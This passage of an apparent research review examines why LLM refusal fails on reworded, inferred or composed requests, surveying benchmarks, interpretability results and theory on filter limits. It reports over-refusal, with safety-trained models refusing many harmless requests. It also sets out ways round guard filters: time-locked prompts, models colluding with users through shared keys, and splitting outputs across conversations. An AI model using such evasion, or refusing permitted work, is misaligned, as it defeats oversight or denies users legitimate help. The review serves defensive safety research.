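The strongest language models can generalize compositionally to some extent, although *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) summarises earlier research as finding that even state-of-the-art models can't. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* reports tests in which models had to combine facts they already knew and answer at once, without writing out any reasoning. A typical question asks which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step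 ones, compared with 9.7% and 3.9% for GPT-4. No model did much better than chance on four steps. When the prompt supplied the facts in tables and repeated the problem, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered all the two-step and three-step questions and more than 75% of the four-step ones. This suggests that much of the difficulty lies in recalling the facts, which a model doesn't have to do when a request supplies its own definitions.

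Smaller models still gain little from learning the parts alone. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on operations such as inserting an item into a list. Training on single operations barely improved performance on mixed sequences of insertions and deletions, while training on the sequences improved performance on both. He, Li and colleagues explain that one early mistake makes every later step wrong, and that the intermediate states in a long sequence may not appear in single-step training. If refusal is like these skills, training on tasks the model must piece together should also improve refusal of plainly stated ones, but training on plainly stated tasks would be a less reliable way to improve refusal of the others. This remains a conjecture because the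 experiments measured only accuracy.

### Following a chain of assignments

Variable binding is one of the simplest ways to piece something together. A text assigns a value to a symbol, and the reader has to use that value wherever the symbol appears. A small transformer can learn to do this from scratch, as Wu, Geiger and Millière showed in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025). Their model read short programs that assigned digits and letters to letters, then asked for the value of one letter. For example, a program might contain

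*p* = 4, *s* = 9, *m* = *p*, *t* = *s*, *d* = *m*

and ask for *d*. The answer is 4, three steps back along the chain from *d* to *m* to *p*. The assignments to *s* and *t* are distractors. The real programs had 16 assignments, and the chains were up to four steps long. The model had 12 layers and 37.8 million parameters, and it trained on 450,000 programs.

It learned in three phases, with transitions between them.

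| Training steps | Accuracy | How the model answered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 800 | about 12% | With a digit, but almost at random |
| 1,200 to 14,000 | 56% | Often with the digit on the first or second line |
| 34,000 to 105,400 | 99%, rising above 99.9% | By following the chain |

In the middle phase, the model relied on a shortcut. Long chains tended to start near the top of a program, so the digit there was often correct. The model was right over 90% of the time when the answer was on the first line, even though it had not learned to follow a chain.

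Wu and colleagues used interchange interventions to find out how the fully trained model worked. They ran the model on a program and on a copy with a different digit at the start of the chain. Then they replaced the activations at one place in the original run with those from the same place in the copy's run. If the model now gave the copy's digit, that place carried the value.

In most programs, the value moved along the chain from line to line. Attention heads, the parts of a layer that copy information between tokens, carried it through the first step at around layers 6 and 7 and through the next at layers 7 and 8. Heads in the last layer then copied it to the position where the model answers. The residual stream worked like a computer's memory, with one part of the activations holding digits and another holding variable names. Swapping only the digit part had the predicted effect in 92%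 of cases, and swapping only the name part in 87%. In four-step chains, the researchers lost track of the value partway.

The finished model also kept part of its shortcut. When the answer was on the first line, the model often sent that digit almost directly to the end of the program, bypassing the chain. Wu and colleagues conclude that the general mechanism builds on the earlier shortcuts instead of replacing them. Their data support this only for the first line, because the second-line shortcut faded. A model can therefore be over 99.9% accurate and still use a rule about position wherever that rule gives the right answer. Similarly, a language model might learn to track forbidden tasks while keeping an older rule about words.

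Large pretrained models also bind names to values, though less tidily. Given "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?", a model can find Ann by her place in the list, by her link to "pie", or by a pointer directly to "Ann". Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found a mixture of all three in nine models with between 2 and 72 billion parameters. With 20 such pairs in the prompt, place in the list controlled the answer for pairs at the beginning and end of the list, but accounted for only about 20% of the model's behavior for pairs in the middle. In the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, the information needed to choose the answer reached the last token only at layers 16 to 18.

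### When the task becomes known

Suppose the word-reversal rule applies and a user writes: "Let *g* mean 'write backwards' and *h* mean 'write in capitals'. Let *m* = *g*. Apply *m* to 'lamp'." The model should refuse. If the user changes *m* = *g* to *m* = *h*, it should answer "LAMP". The two requests differ by only one letter, so the model has no good reason to treat them differently until it works out what *m* stands for.

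Let *x* and *x*′ be the two requests, and let **z** be the activations that determine whether the model refuses. If

**z**(*x*) = **z**(*x*′), then *R*(*x*) = *R*(*x*′),

and the model must be wrong about one of them. It will either reverse the word or refuse to capitalise it. The activations will never be exactly equal, because one letter differs, but they have to differ in a way that reflects the operation. If the model forms its refusal decision before it resolves *m*, that decision can't depend on the task.

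This is an inference from how such networks compute, and none of the experiments on binding measured refusal. It matters in practice only if models decide whether to refuse before they have worked out what the symbols stand for.

A similar problem does occur with facts. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model must first identify John Lennon and then Yoko Ono. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) found that models usually identified the intermediate answer (here, Lennon) in early layers and the final answer (Ono) in later ones. Sometimes a model could recall both facts separately but still completed the combined prompt incorrectly. In four of the six models, the intermediate answer appeared later on average in these failures than in the successes.

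Biran and colleagues then copied activations from a later layer back into an earlier one, giving the model more layers to finish. For up to 66% of the failures, at least one choice of layers produced the right answer. They tried many pairs of layers and counted any success, which inflates this figure, but the result suggests that the model sometimes computes the intermediate answer after the layers that could have used it. A model might likewise work out that *m* means "write backwards" only after the layers that would have triggered a refusal.

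Other evidence counts against a single early decision about whether to refuse. Li and Harris (2026), in *SafeDepth*, studied systems that save computation by skipping layers for some tokens. One of them, FlexiDepth, skips only layers in the upper half of a 32-layer Llama 3 model. On the WildJailbreak test set, the share of harmful responses rose from 8% for the full model to 42% with FlexiDepth. Li and Harris could detect harmful intent in earlier layers, yet running or skipping a single later layer could still change whether the answer was safe. Refusal therefore depends on late layers too, but these results don't show whether those layers can respond to a task the model has only just worked out, because the signs of harm were already present in earlier layers.

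An experiment with the word-reversal rule could test this inference. Researchers would write many pairs like the one above, with zero to four extra assignments linking *m* to its operation, and keep only the pairs that the model carries out correctly before learning the rule. They would then train the model to refuse plain requests for reversal and have it respond without written reasoning. They could swap activations between the two requests in a pair, layer by layer, to find where the model resolves *m* and how late a change of operation can still affect refusal.

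If timing is the problem, the model should fail mainly when it resolves *m* too late to affect refusal, and copying later activations back to earlier layers should make it refuse the forbidden request but not the permitted one. If it fails just as often when it resolves *m* early, the cause must be something else. For instance, refusal training may never have linked the resolved operation to refusing.

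### Stated and inferred requests

In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) measured how refusal changes when a model has to infer a harmful task. They gave 15 models 100 harmful requests from AdvBench. They either stated each request outright or left the model to infer it from incomplete information within a single prompt, at three levels of difficulty. A judge model scored each answer from 1 to 5 on how fully it carried out the original request, and only a 5 counted as unsafe.

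With no other text in the prompt, the average safe rate was 100% for stated requests. For inferred requests, it fell from 60% to 54% to 52% as the inference became harder. Placing the same material in unrelated texts of 64,000 tokens lowered the rate for stated requests only to 95%, but the average for inferred requests from 55% to 42%.

All 15 models had a safe rate of 100% on stated requests with no added text, but their rates varied widely in other conditions. The table gives other safe rates for eight of the models, averaged over the three levels of inference.

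| Model | Inferred, no added text | Stated, long text | Inferred, long text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-oss-120b | 91 | 98 | 40 |
| GPT-5.2 | 85 | 100 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81 | 100 | 52 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75 | 100 | 71 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 44 | 100 | 60 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35 | 96 | 15 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24 | 91 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8 | 91 | 22 |

GPT-5.2 did far better than Gemini 3 Pro, so a capable model doesn't have to fail this often. But some answers counted as safe may have been vague or mistaken rather than refusals, which may be why two models in the table became safer when the text was longer.

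The stated requests may also have been unusually easy to refuse, because AdvBench's wording is familiar and openly alarming. When the model has to infer a request, the prompt can lose that familiar wording as well as the explicit statement of the task. A fairer comparison would include the same requests stated outright in new wording.

Familiarity probably explains only part of the gap. GPT-4o mini gave unsafe answers to at most 13.5% of requests in any of Zhou and colleagues' five forms, but to about two-thirds of the inferred requests in Fu and colleagues' test, even with no added text. The studies used different judges and not quite the same requests, but the difference is large.

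### Did the models understand the task?

A model might fail to refuse an inferred request because it never worked out what the request was. Fu and colleagues checked this with harmless tasks on matching topics, which the model also had to infer. GPT-oss-20b reconstructed 95% to 100% of them at every level of difficulty and length of text. Its safe rate on the harmful requests fell from 86–91% with no added text to 40–53% in the longest texts.

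In the earlier formula for unsafe compliance, *u*(1 − *hr*), the control suggests that *u*, the share of requests the model can carry out, is close to 1. For the hardest inferences in the longest texts, unsafe compliance was 60%, so *hr* was about 0.4. The control can't separate failures to register harm (*h*) from failures to act on it (*r*), and it doesn't show how the model processed any particular harmful request. GPT-oss-20b may find harmful tasks harder to reconstruct than harmless ones, in which case *u* would be below 1 and *hr* below 0.4.

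In the control, accuracy fell to 75% in the longest texts when the harmless task was stated outright, which is oddly lower than when the model had to infer the task. The accuracy score may therefore reflect something besides understanding, such as how easily the model notices the relevant material among unrelated text.

Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the incomplete information could still contain hints of harm. Such hints would make refusal easier, so models might do even worse without them. The hints would also make successes harder to interpret, because a model that refused might have reacted to a suspicious detail without inferring the task. Measuring refusal as well as accuracy in the harmless control, with equally suspicious details, would help distinguish reacting to a detail from inferring the task.

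The main scores come from one judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, which also helped prepare the material. In a check with three other judges, chance-corrected agreement was above 0.92. A quirk of the main judge is therefore unlikely to explain such large differences, though different models can make the same mistake.

### More reasoning before the answer

Some models have a setting for how much reasoning they write before answering. Fu and colleagues found that raising it from low to medium to high in GPT-oss-120b increased the safe rate on inferred requests from 72% to 91% to 92% when no text was added. The gain was larger in the longest texts, where the inference was harder and the rate rose from 12% to 40% to 63%.

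They also classified GPT-oss-20b's failures on 16,000-token texts by reading its written reasoning. In some, the model put the task together but didn't recognise it as harmful. In others, which they call "warning-compliance", the model gave a warning and helped anyway, judging by the label. The figures are percentages of all answers.

| Reasoning effort | Safe | Harm not recognised | Warning, then help |
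| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 7 | 72.7 | 20.3 |
| Medium | 60 | 21.7 | 17.7 |
| High | 76 | 13.0 | 10.0 |

Fu and colleagues suggest that more reasoning helps partly because the model recognises harm more often. Their figures imply it also acts on that recognition more often. Assuming the model had recognised the harm whenever it answered safely, recognition rose from 27% of cases at low effort to 86% at high effort, and the share of those cases that ended safely rose from about a quarter to 88%. These estimates are rough, because some safe answers may simply have been incomplete. The written reasoning may also leave out part of what determined the answer.

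Written reasoning lets a model state the inferred task before it responds, so refusal habits learned from stated requests could apply even if a single pass through its layers resolves the task too late. The benefit of more reasoning effort is consistent with this, but many failures occur even after the task has appeared in the reasoning. Kimi K2 Thinking, a model built to reason before answering, was safe on only 51% to 65% of inferred requests with no added text. Late resolution can't fully explain failures in which the model has already written out the task. Refusal training may mostly pair refusals with tasks in the user's words, which would make a task in the model's own words a new combination, like "jump twice". Training models to reason about a written policy might address this.

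Safety training designed for reasoning models helped in Fu and colleagues' tests, but it had a serious drawback. They compared a 7-billion-parameter model with two versions given this training, SafePath and STAR-1. The table gives percentages averaged over the three levels of inference.

| Model | Safe, stated | Safe, inferred | Harmless XSTest requests refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 72 | 34 | 1.6 |
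| With SafePath | 100 | 82 | 41.2 |
| With STAR-1 | 100 | 55 | 36.4 |

STAR-1 made the model refuse over a third of harmless requests, but the model still gave unsafe answers to 45% of the harmful requests it had to infer. SafePath did much better on inferred requests, but it also refused harmless requests most often. Its gain could come from recognising inferred tasks or from refusing more requests of every kind. To tell which, researchers would need to give the model harmless tasks to infer and count how many it refuses.

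## How far refusal can follow the task in principle

Many of the failures described so far could come from gaps in the training data, which developers could fill with more examples in more forms. But three theoretical arguments suggest that some failures would remain no matter what data developers used. According to the first, no procedure can always work out what a text does. According to the second, a filter with less computing power than the model it guards can miss content the model can interpret. According to the third, safe behavior depends on the task in a more complicated way than merely competent behavior does, which makes it harder to learn from examples.

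### Programs that no filter can judge

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) studies filters that check a model's inputs or outputs against a developer's rules. The paper calls a rule syntactic if it concerns the characters in a text, such as a ban on listed slurs, and semantic if it concerns what the text means or does, such as a ban on instructions for crime. A computer can check for a listed word by searching the text. But the paper argues that when a semantic rule covers programs, checking it can be undecidable, which means that no algorithm gives the right answer in every case.

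The argument rests on Rice's theorem, which H. G. Rice published in 1953. The theorem covers any property that depends on what a program computes rather than on its text, and that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it has such a property.

The word-reversal rule shows why. Suppose a developer also forbids the model to write programs that reverse whatever word a user types in. To enforce this, the developer wants a checker that reads any program and correctly reports whether it reverses words. Now take any program *P* and build another, *Q*, that works in two steps:

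1. Run *P* and ignore its result.
2. Reverse the word that the user typed in.

If *P* eventually stops, *Q* reverses every word. If *P* runs forever, *Q* never reaches step 2 and reverses nothing. The checker's verdict on *Q* would therefore reveal whether *P* ever stops. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can determine this for every program, so the checker can't exist.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives an example of a short program that nobody knows how to classify. A version adapted to the reversal rule would search the even numbers from 4 upward for one that isn't the sum of two primes, and reverse a word only if it found one. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists, but this was still an open problem when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026, so nobody could tell whether the program would ever break the rule.

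The argument assumes that the text contains or describes a program, that the language can express any computation, and that the rule concerns what the program does. It also assumes that the program can run for any length of time and that the filter must be right about every program. The last two assumptions are the easiest to reject.

Glukhov and colleagues concede that Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to real models, because computers have limited memory and models write answers of limited length. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) show in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that if a model can produce any finite text, a perfect filter exists exactly when some algorithm can decide whether any given text breaks the rule. If answers have a maximum length, there are finitely many of them, so a perfect filter always exists, even if it is just an enormous list of forbidden answers. But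 if the rule is undecidable, no single algorithm can take any maximum length and produce the right filter for it, so knowing that a filter exists is little help in building one.

A time limit also makes the question decidable. If programs may run for at most *T* steps, the developer can run each one for *T* steps and watch what it does. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker that is always right can be much faster than this on every program. The proof uses a program that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The program reverses a word if the checker permits it to run, and does nothing if the checker forbids it. Any verdict the checker reaches before time runs out is therefore wrong.

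Such programs seem to be rare unless someone writes them on purpose. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, of which 1.6% ever performed a forbidden action. Running the 24-instruction programs for 8 steps missed 30% of the violations, but running programs of any length for 128 steps missed none. Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstruction is "adversarial rather than typical". Random programs this short are a poor guide to real software, and the error rates leave out programs whose behavior Pérez-Acle couldn't determine, which may include the hardest cases. Still, the results give no reason to expect frequent failures in ordinary use.

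Amer and colleagues prove more generally that, for any model and any rule, there is a filter that blocks every forbidden answer and wrongly blocks less than 0.1% of what the model writes. The filter passes only the permitted answers on a finite list that covers 99.9% of the model's output. Again, the proof gives no general way to compile the list. A low average error also offers little protection against a user who looks for the exceptions.

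### The cost of refusing what a model can't interpret

The filter in that example blocks every forbidden answer because it blocks whatever it doesn't recognise. A model could do the same by refusing any request whose task it can't work out. It would avoid unsafe compliance without solving an undecidable problem, but it would also refuse some harmless requests. Amer and colleagues prove that if a rule is undecidable and the model can produce any text, every filter that blocks all forbidden answers also blocks infinitely many permitted ones.

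Infinitely many answers could still be a tiny share of what users want. Pérez-Acle measured the share for very small machines, which can all be classified exactly. A simple test that accepted only machines with no forbidden instruction let through 72% of the permitted machines with three internal states but only 47% of those with five. More elaborate tests would do better, but the trend suggests that a crude rule of refusing anything doubtful rejects a larger share of permitted programs as programs become more complex.

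Amer and colleagues add that blocking more answers doesn't necessarily make people safer. For instance, a security tool might withhold an unfamiliar method that a user needs to recognise a weakness. They present this as a possibility, not as something they observed in a real filter.

Undecidability explains few of the failures in earlier sections. Recognizing that a question in French or the past tense calls for a reversed word doesn't require predicting whether a program will stop. Undecidability matters mainly when a model writes a program for the user to run later. If the user instead asks the model to run a program on "lamp" and report the result, a model that arrives at "pmal" has finished the computation and can check the answer against the rule before giving it.

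### Disguised and divided answers

Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to answers of limited length, so Glukhov and colleagues offer another proof that does. Their filter has access only to the answer, and it must block a disguised version of a forbidden answer if the user knows how to decode it. But any text could be a disguised version of some other text. Under the reversal rule, for example, a user who knows to read "lamp" from right to left gets "pmal", and every other word can be reversed in the same way. Because the filter has no information about what the user can decode, it must permit either everything or nothing.

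The proof's assumptions are too strong for it to show that refusal can't follow the task. A disguised answer helps the user only if the user can undo the disguise, and the model normally learns which disguise to use from the conversation. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that their proof doesn't cover filters that read both the request and the answer, and a model deciding whether to refuse has access to both.

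They also argue that permitted answers can combine into a forbidden one, as "pm" and "al" combine into "pmal". If a user asks for the parts in separate conversations, a filter that checks one conversation at a time can't detect the combination. In the extreme case, a filter that allows only two answers still lets a user obtain any text by asking enough yes-or-no questions. To prevent this, the filter would have to give the same answer to every question.

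That extreme case requires a model that will answer questions about a text it isn't allowed to give, and a user who knows how to fit the parts together. Glukhov and colleagues point out that very small parts may be useless for this reason. For example, a user who can assemble "pmal" from separate letters already knows the answer.

Dividing a task also differs from rewording it, because each part is a task of its own. Even if refusal follows the task perfectly, such cases limit how much safety a developer can get from judging each request separately. Glukhov and colleagues therefore recommend methods from computer security, such as access controls and user monitoring.

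*Position* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024), a later version of the paper, distinguishes outside filters from the model's own safety training and studies only the filters. Rice's theorem applies to both, since a model is also an algorithm. The proof about disguised answers is harder to extend to safety training, because it depends on what the filter can't observe.

### Filters with less time than the model

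A filter may lack the computing time to work out what a request asks for, even if it could do so in principle. Developers often use a small guard model to screen requests to a larger one, since a large guard would be slow and expensive. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that this arrangement can fail however well the developer trains the guard.

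The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. Such a puzzle is quick to make and hides a message that nobody can read without doing a set amount of computation, even with many computers working at once. In the standard example, opening the puzzle means squaring a number over and over, each time keeping only the remainder after division by a very large number. Whoever made the puzzle can take a shortcut because they know the two primes that multiply to give the large number, and cryptographers assume that nobody else can. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of the paper, also assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

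In simplified form, the theorem is as follows. For every source *G* of varied harmless prompts, there exist a model *M* and a second source *G*′, about as fast as *G*, such that

- prompts from *G*′ can make *M* produce harmful answers, and
- no filter that runs much faster than *M* can distinguish prompts from *G*′ from prompts from *G*.

In the proof, an attacker locks a harmful request inside a puzzle and hides the puzzle in an ordinary-looking prompt. Suppose the puzzle takes 500 steps to open, and the model can spend 1,000 steps on a prompt but the filter only 100. The model can open the puzzle and answer whatever request is inside. If the request is "Reverse the word 'lamp'", it answers "pmal". The filter can't distinguish the harmful prompt from a harmless one in 100 steps, and more training examples wouldn't change that. It can block harmful prompts only by blocking harmless ones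 just as often.

The result is an existence claim. Ball and colleagues designed *M* for the proof, to look for hidden puzzles and follow what it finds, and they concede that this behavior may seem contrived. They reply that a filter imposed from outside, for example by a regulator, should work for every model, so a single counterexample rules out a general guarantee. They also point to weaknesses in cryptography and software that once looked artificial and later led to real attacks. This is a good argument against promises of a filter that works for all models, but it is much less informative about how often a particular filter will fail on a particular model.

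The theorem also doesn't explain why ordinary rewording affects refusal, since a request reworded as a question about the past contains no puzzle. Andriushchenko and Flammarion taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse such questions with a few hundred examples and no extra computing power, so the model had previously failed to refuse them for lack of training.

### When the model judges for itself

The theorem about prompts depends on the filter having less time than the model and being unable to see inside it. A model that decides for itself whether to refuse has neither limitation. It must solve the puzzle to learn what it is being asked to do, and by then it has the request in plain words. Ball and colleagues conclude that an aligned system's intelligence "cannot be separated from its judgment". Their result supports building refusal into the model instead of relying only on outside filters.

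A model with enough computing power to work out a request doesn't necessarily use it to decide whether to refuse. If the model commits to answering before it has worked out the request, the part that made the decision is much like a filter that ran out of time. This is only an analogy, because the theorem doesn't cover parts of a network, and later computation can override an early decision. But it fits the results on inferred tasks, where models refused more often when they wrote more reasoning first.

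Having the model judge requests itself also won't help if it is working with the user. Ball and colleagues prove further versions of the theorem in which the model and a malicious user share a secret key, or the user hides the request with a key that the model has published. These versions don't need time-lock puzzles, and they defeat filters that have much more computing time than the model. Here the model understands the request and complies anyway, so better recognition of the task wouldn't help.

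Another of their theorems concerns filters that read the model's answers. It holds even for filters with more computing time than the model, but it assumes that harm is extremely hard to compute. Their example is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that certain kinds of client be excluded. Neither the filter nor the model can measure the harm directly, so a model judging its own answers could miss it too. Ball and colleagues note that a filter for answers is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. Reversed words are an example, since anyone who has seen the request can check "pmal" against "lamp".

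### Why safety may be harder to learn than skill

In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) consider a learner with enough time and enough information about the request. They argue that systems that learn to act safely on some tasks often fail to do so on new ones, even when they can carry out the new tasks, because the safe way to do a task can change more sharply from one task to the next than the simplest way does.

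They measure this with the Lipschitz constant, which describes how fast a function's output can change as its input changes. For a function *f*, it is the smallest number *L* such that

|*f*(*x*) − *f*(*y*)| ≤ *L* |*x* − *y*| for every *x* and *y*.

Suppose a drone's task is a number *x* between 0 and 1 that gives the position of its target. A teacher who ignores safety steers at an angle of 10*x* degrees, so *L* is 10. A careful teacher has to avoid a pillar. She passes it on the right for targets up to 0.50 and on the left from 0.51 on, so her angle changes from 5 degrees to −45. This 50-degree change over a distance of 0.01 makes *L* at least 5,000.

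Suppose a learner performs perfectly on a target at 0.50, then uses the same angle for a new target at 0.52. It is wrong by only 0.2 degrees if it copied the careless teacher, but if it copied the careful one, it is wrong by about 50 degrees and passes the pillar on the wrong side.

Slutzky and colleagues prove a result of this kind for a standard problem in control theory. A system's state changes by a fixed linear rule, and a controller acts on it to keep the state near a target without using too much effort. The task is a table of weights that sets how much each kind of deviation matters. The unsafe controller does best on average under random disturbances, and the safe one does best under the worst disturbances within a fixed limit. Under certain conditions, the constants of the two maps from task to controller satisfy

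*L*(safe) ≥ [*α*³ / (*a*(2 + 4*b*))] × *L*(unsafe).

Here *a* measures how strongly the current state carries over into the next, and *b* measures how strongly actions affect the system relative to their cost. The value of *α*, which is at most 1, measures how far the extremes of these properties coincide in one part of the system.

If actions have unit strength and unit cost, then *b* = 1. With *α* = 1 and *a* = 0.01, the safe map's constant is at least 17 times the unsafe map's. With *a* = 0.2, the multiplier is only 0.83, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the safe map is steeper. Even the large ratio doesn't necessarily mean that the safe map is unusually steep. Another of their bounds shows that the unsafe constant is at most 0.06 when *a* = 0.01, so the ratio is large at least partly because the unsafe controller hardly depends on the task.

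Slutzky and colleagues acknowledge that the multiplier can fall below 1, but in simulations the safe map's estimated constant was consistently the larger of the two, even when the theorem's conditions didn't hold. They also note that the proof concerns Lipschitz constants and relies on earlier research to connect these with errors on new tasks. The connection is loose because the constant reflects a function's steepest change anywhere, and a function can be steep in one small region but easy to learn everywhere else.

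### Quadcopters and a customer-records agent

The experiments measured errors on new tasks directly. In one, a small neural network learned to fly a simulated quadcopter to different targets by imitating a teacher. There were two safe teachers, one that avoided a fixed set of banned regions and one that coped with hostile pushes, and an unsafe teacher that ignored both dangers.

In another, the language model Llama 3.2 1B learned to manage customer records through a simulated web browser. The teacher was GPT-5.2, with or without safety requirements in its prompt. These included telling the user before saving personal information and warning about invalid email addresses.

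The table shows how far each learner's actions departed from its teacher's. The units differ between experiments, so the numbers can be compared only within the same experiment.

| Experiment | Teacher | Error on tasks seen in training | Error on new tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear control | safe | 2.2 | 4,018 |
| | unsafe | 1.4 | 34 |
| Quadcopter | safe, avoids banned regions | 0.6 | 145 |
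| | safe, copes with pushes | 0.7 | 194 |
| | unsafe | 0.3 | 25 |
| Customer records | safe | 16.5 | 25.9 |
| | unsafe | 15.8 | 16.9 |

The language model imitated safe and unsafe behavior about equally well on familiar tasks. On new tasks, its imitation error rose by 57% with the safe teacher and 7% with the unsafe teacher. The gap was much larger in the other two experiments, but the learners there were specialised networks and controllers with no general knowledge.

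These errors of imitation aren't necessarily harmful, because a learner can depart from a safe teacher and still do something safe, such as giving a warning in different words. Llama 3.2 1B is tiny by current standards, and a more capable model might infer from a few examples that it should always warn about invalid addresses. The experiment doesn't show whether the gap shrinks as models improve.

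### New tasks and new wordings

All these results concern new tasks, whereas most of the failures in earlier sections involved new wordings of old tasks. Rewording has no counterpart in the theorem, because each task is given as a table of numbers in a fixed format. Whether the theorem is relevant to rewording depends on how a model measures the distance between two requests.

If we measure the distance between requests by spelling, refusal has to change sharply between nearby requests, because "reverse" and "rehearse" look alike but require opposite decisions. If we measure it by task, a French request to reverse "lamp" is at distance zero from the English one, and a request to rehearse "lamp" is far from both.

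A model's activations can provide a distance of this second kind. Suppose the requests to reverse "lamp" and to rehearse "lamp" are 0.01 apart by this measure. For the probability of refusal to fall from 1 to 0 between them, the Lipschitz constant must be at least 100. If the requests are 1 apart, a constant of 1 could be enough.

A model that already represents different wordings of a task alike should therefore handle new wordings more easily than new tasks. Kompella and Mahajan's results suggest that the middle layers of Sarvam-30B represent tasks this way to some extent across languages. If such a model still answers a harmful request in a new wording, mismatched generalization is a more plausible cause than the complexity of safe behavior, which is unlikely to be the reason. Refusal training may not have linked the shared representation to refusing. Slutzky and colleagues suggest learning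 representations that simplify the relationship between tasks and safe behavior.

Refusing is also simpler than flying safely. A careful pilot needs a different route for each target, but a model can decline every request to reverse a word with the same sentence. Its behavior has to change only at the boundary between forbidden and permitted tasks. This boundary is easy to state for word reversal but probably complicated for fraud or weapons, where a small change can make a request harmless. Many of the examples a developer needs may therefore lie near the boundary.

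Slutzky and colleagues' argument may apply better to OpenAI's method for GPT-5, which rewards answers that are both safe and helpful. Such answers must leave out different details for different tasks, much as the pilot must choose different routes. If the result carries over to language, this kind of safety should extend to new tasks less easily than refusal does. To test this, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same harmful requests, one to refuse and the other to give safe, helpful answers. They could then compare how well each copy's behavior carries over to new tasks and to new wordings of old ones.

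## Training on matched pairs and on internal signals

If a model already represents a French request to reverse "lamp" much like the English one, it only needs to learn to link that shared representation to refusal. The obvious way to teach this is to reword harmful requests in many forms and add them to the refusal data, but the model may then learn to refuse requests based on their form rather than the task.

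Suppose a developer wants a model to refuse to reverse words, and adds to its training data a hundred French requests for reversals, each paired with a refusal, but no other French. The rule "refuse anything in French" fits these new examples as well as "refuse reversals" does, so the model may also refuse a French request to translate a menu. Andriushchenko and Flammarion may have seen this effect when they trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse past-tense requests and it also began refusing harmless requests more often.

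To stop a form from becoming a cue, the developer can add harmless requests in the same form until

P(harmful | form) = P(harmful) for every form in the data.

Knowing the form then gives the model no help in predicting whether to refuse.

### The same forms for harmful and harmless requests

*Refusing Intent, Not Form* applies this idea in a method called WIFA. The researchers took 250 harmful requests from AdvBench and 500 harmless instructions from a general set, and put each one into the same seven forms, so every form appears with both harmful and harmless requests. Some forms present the request as part of academic work, a story or a thought experiment. Others press the model to play a role or restrict how it may phrase its answer.

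All versions of one request form an intent group and share a target answer. The target restates the request in plain words, then repeats the model's original answer to the plain request. If a story contains a request for "lamp" backwards, the target is a statement that the request is to reverse "lamp", followed by a refusal. If the same story contains a request for "lamp" in capitals instead, the target is a statement of that request, followed by "LAMP". Restating the request may help for the same reason that explanations naming the specific act helped in Kim and Kim's experiments.

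The researchers tested each ingredient separately on Qwen2.5-7B. The table gives the model's refusal rates on harmful SORRY-Bench requests, averaged over five kinds of rewording, and on OR-Bench's hard harmless requests.

| Training data | Reworded harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 22.1 | 25.7 |
| Harmful requests only | 38.7 | 65.6 |
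| Harmful, plus plain harmless | 40.8 | 72.7 |
| Harmful, plus harmless in the same forms | 43.6 | 76.0 |
| Harmful, plus plain harmless, with restating | 47.5 | 52.9 |
| Harmful, plus harmless in the same forms, with restating | 63.6 | 69.7 |

Training on harmful requests alone backfired, raising refusal of reworded harmful requests by 17 percentage points but refusal of harmless ones by 40. Testing only plain harmful requests would have missed the difference between these training sets, because every trained version refused at least 98.5% of the requests in HarmBench.

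The explanation that forms become cues has less support. If such cues were the main cause of over-refusal, adding harmless requests in the same forms to training should have lowered the over-refusal rate, but it rose to 76%. OR-Bench can't settle the question because its requests don't come in the seven forms. Settling it would require testing on harmless requests in those forms, which the researchers used only for training.

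Besides the seven forms, the full WIFA set includes 500 plain harmful requests with refusals but no plain harmless requests. Plain wording therefore predicted refusal perfectly, which could explain some of the 69.7% over-refusal. In the versions with restating, over-refusal was lower when the harmless requests were plain. Without restating, it was still 73% even with plain harmless requests, so this imbalance can't be the whole cause.

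One remedy, WIFA-Boost, adds a second round of training that repeats the harmful examples and replaces the harmless ones with their plain originals. Refusal of reworded harmful requests stayed about the same, at 63.7%, and over-refusal fell to 56.0%. But in that round the seven forms again appear only with refusals, which is the pattern WIFA was designed to avoid, so the model may be refusing some of the reworded harmful requests because of their form rather than their content.

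The order of the two rounds also had a large effect. When the researchers reversed it, the final model refused 22.2% of reworded harmful requests, almost the same as the original model, even though training on the last round's data alone had produced 63.6%. They argue that the balanced data must come first, but they used only one training seed, so the result could also come from an unlucky run.

### Scoring an intent group

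The other remedy, A-GCRT, changes the loss as well as the data. It gives each version of a request a score *s* at the point where the model has restated the request and is about to answer. The score compares the model's preference for refusal openings, such as "I'm sorry", with its preference for openings such as "Sure" or "Here":

*s* = (highest logit among refusal openings) − (highest logit among answer openings).

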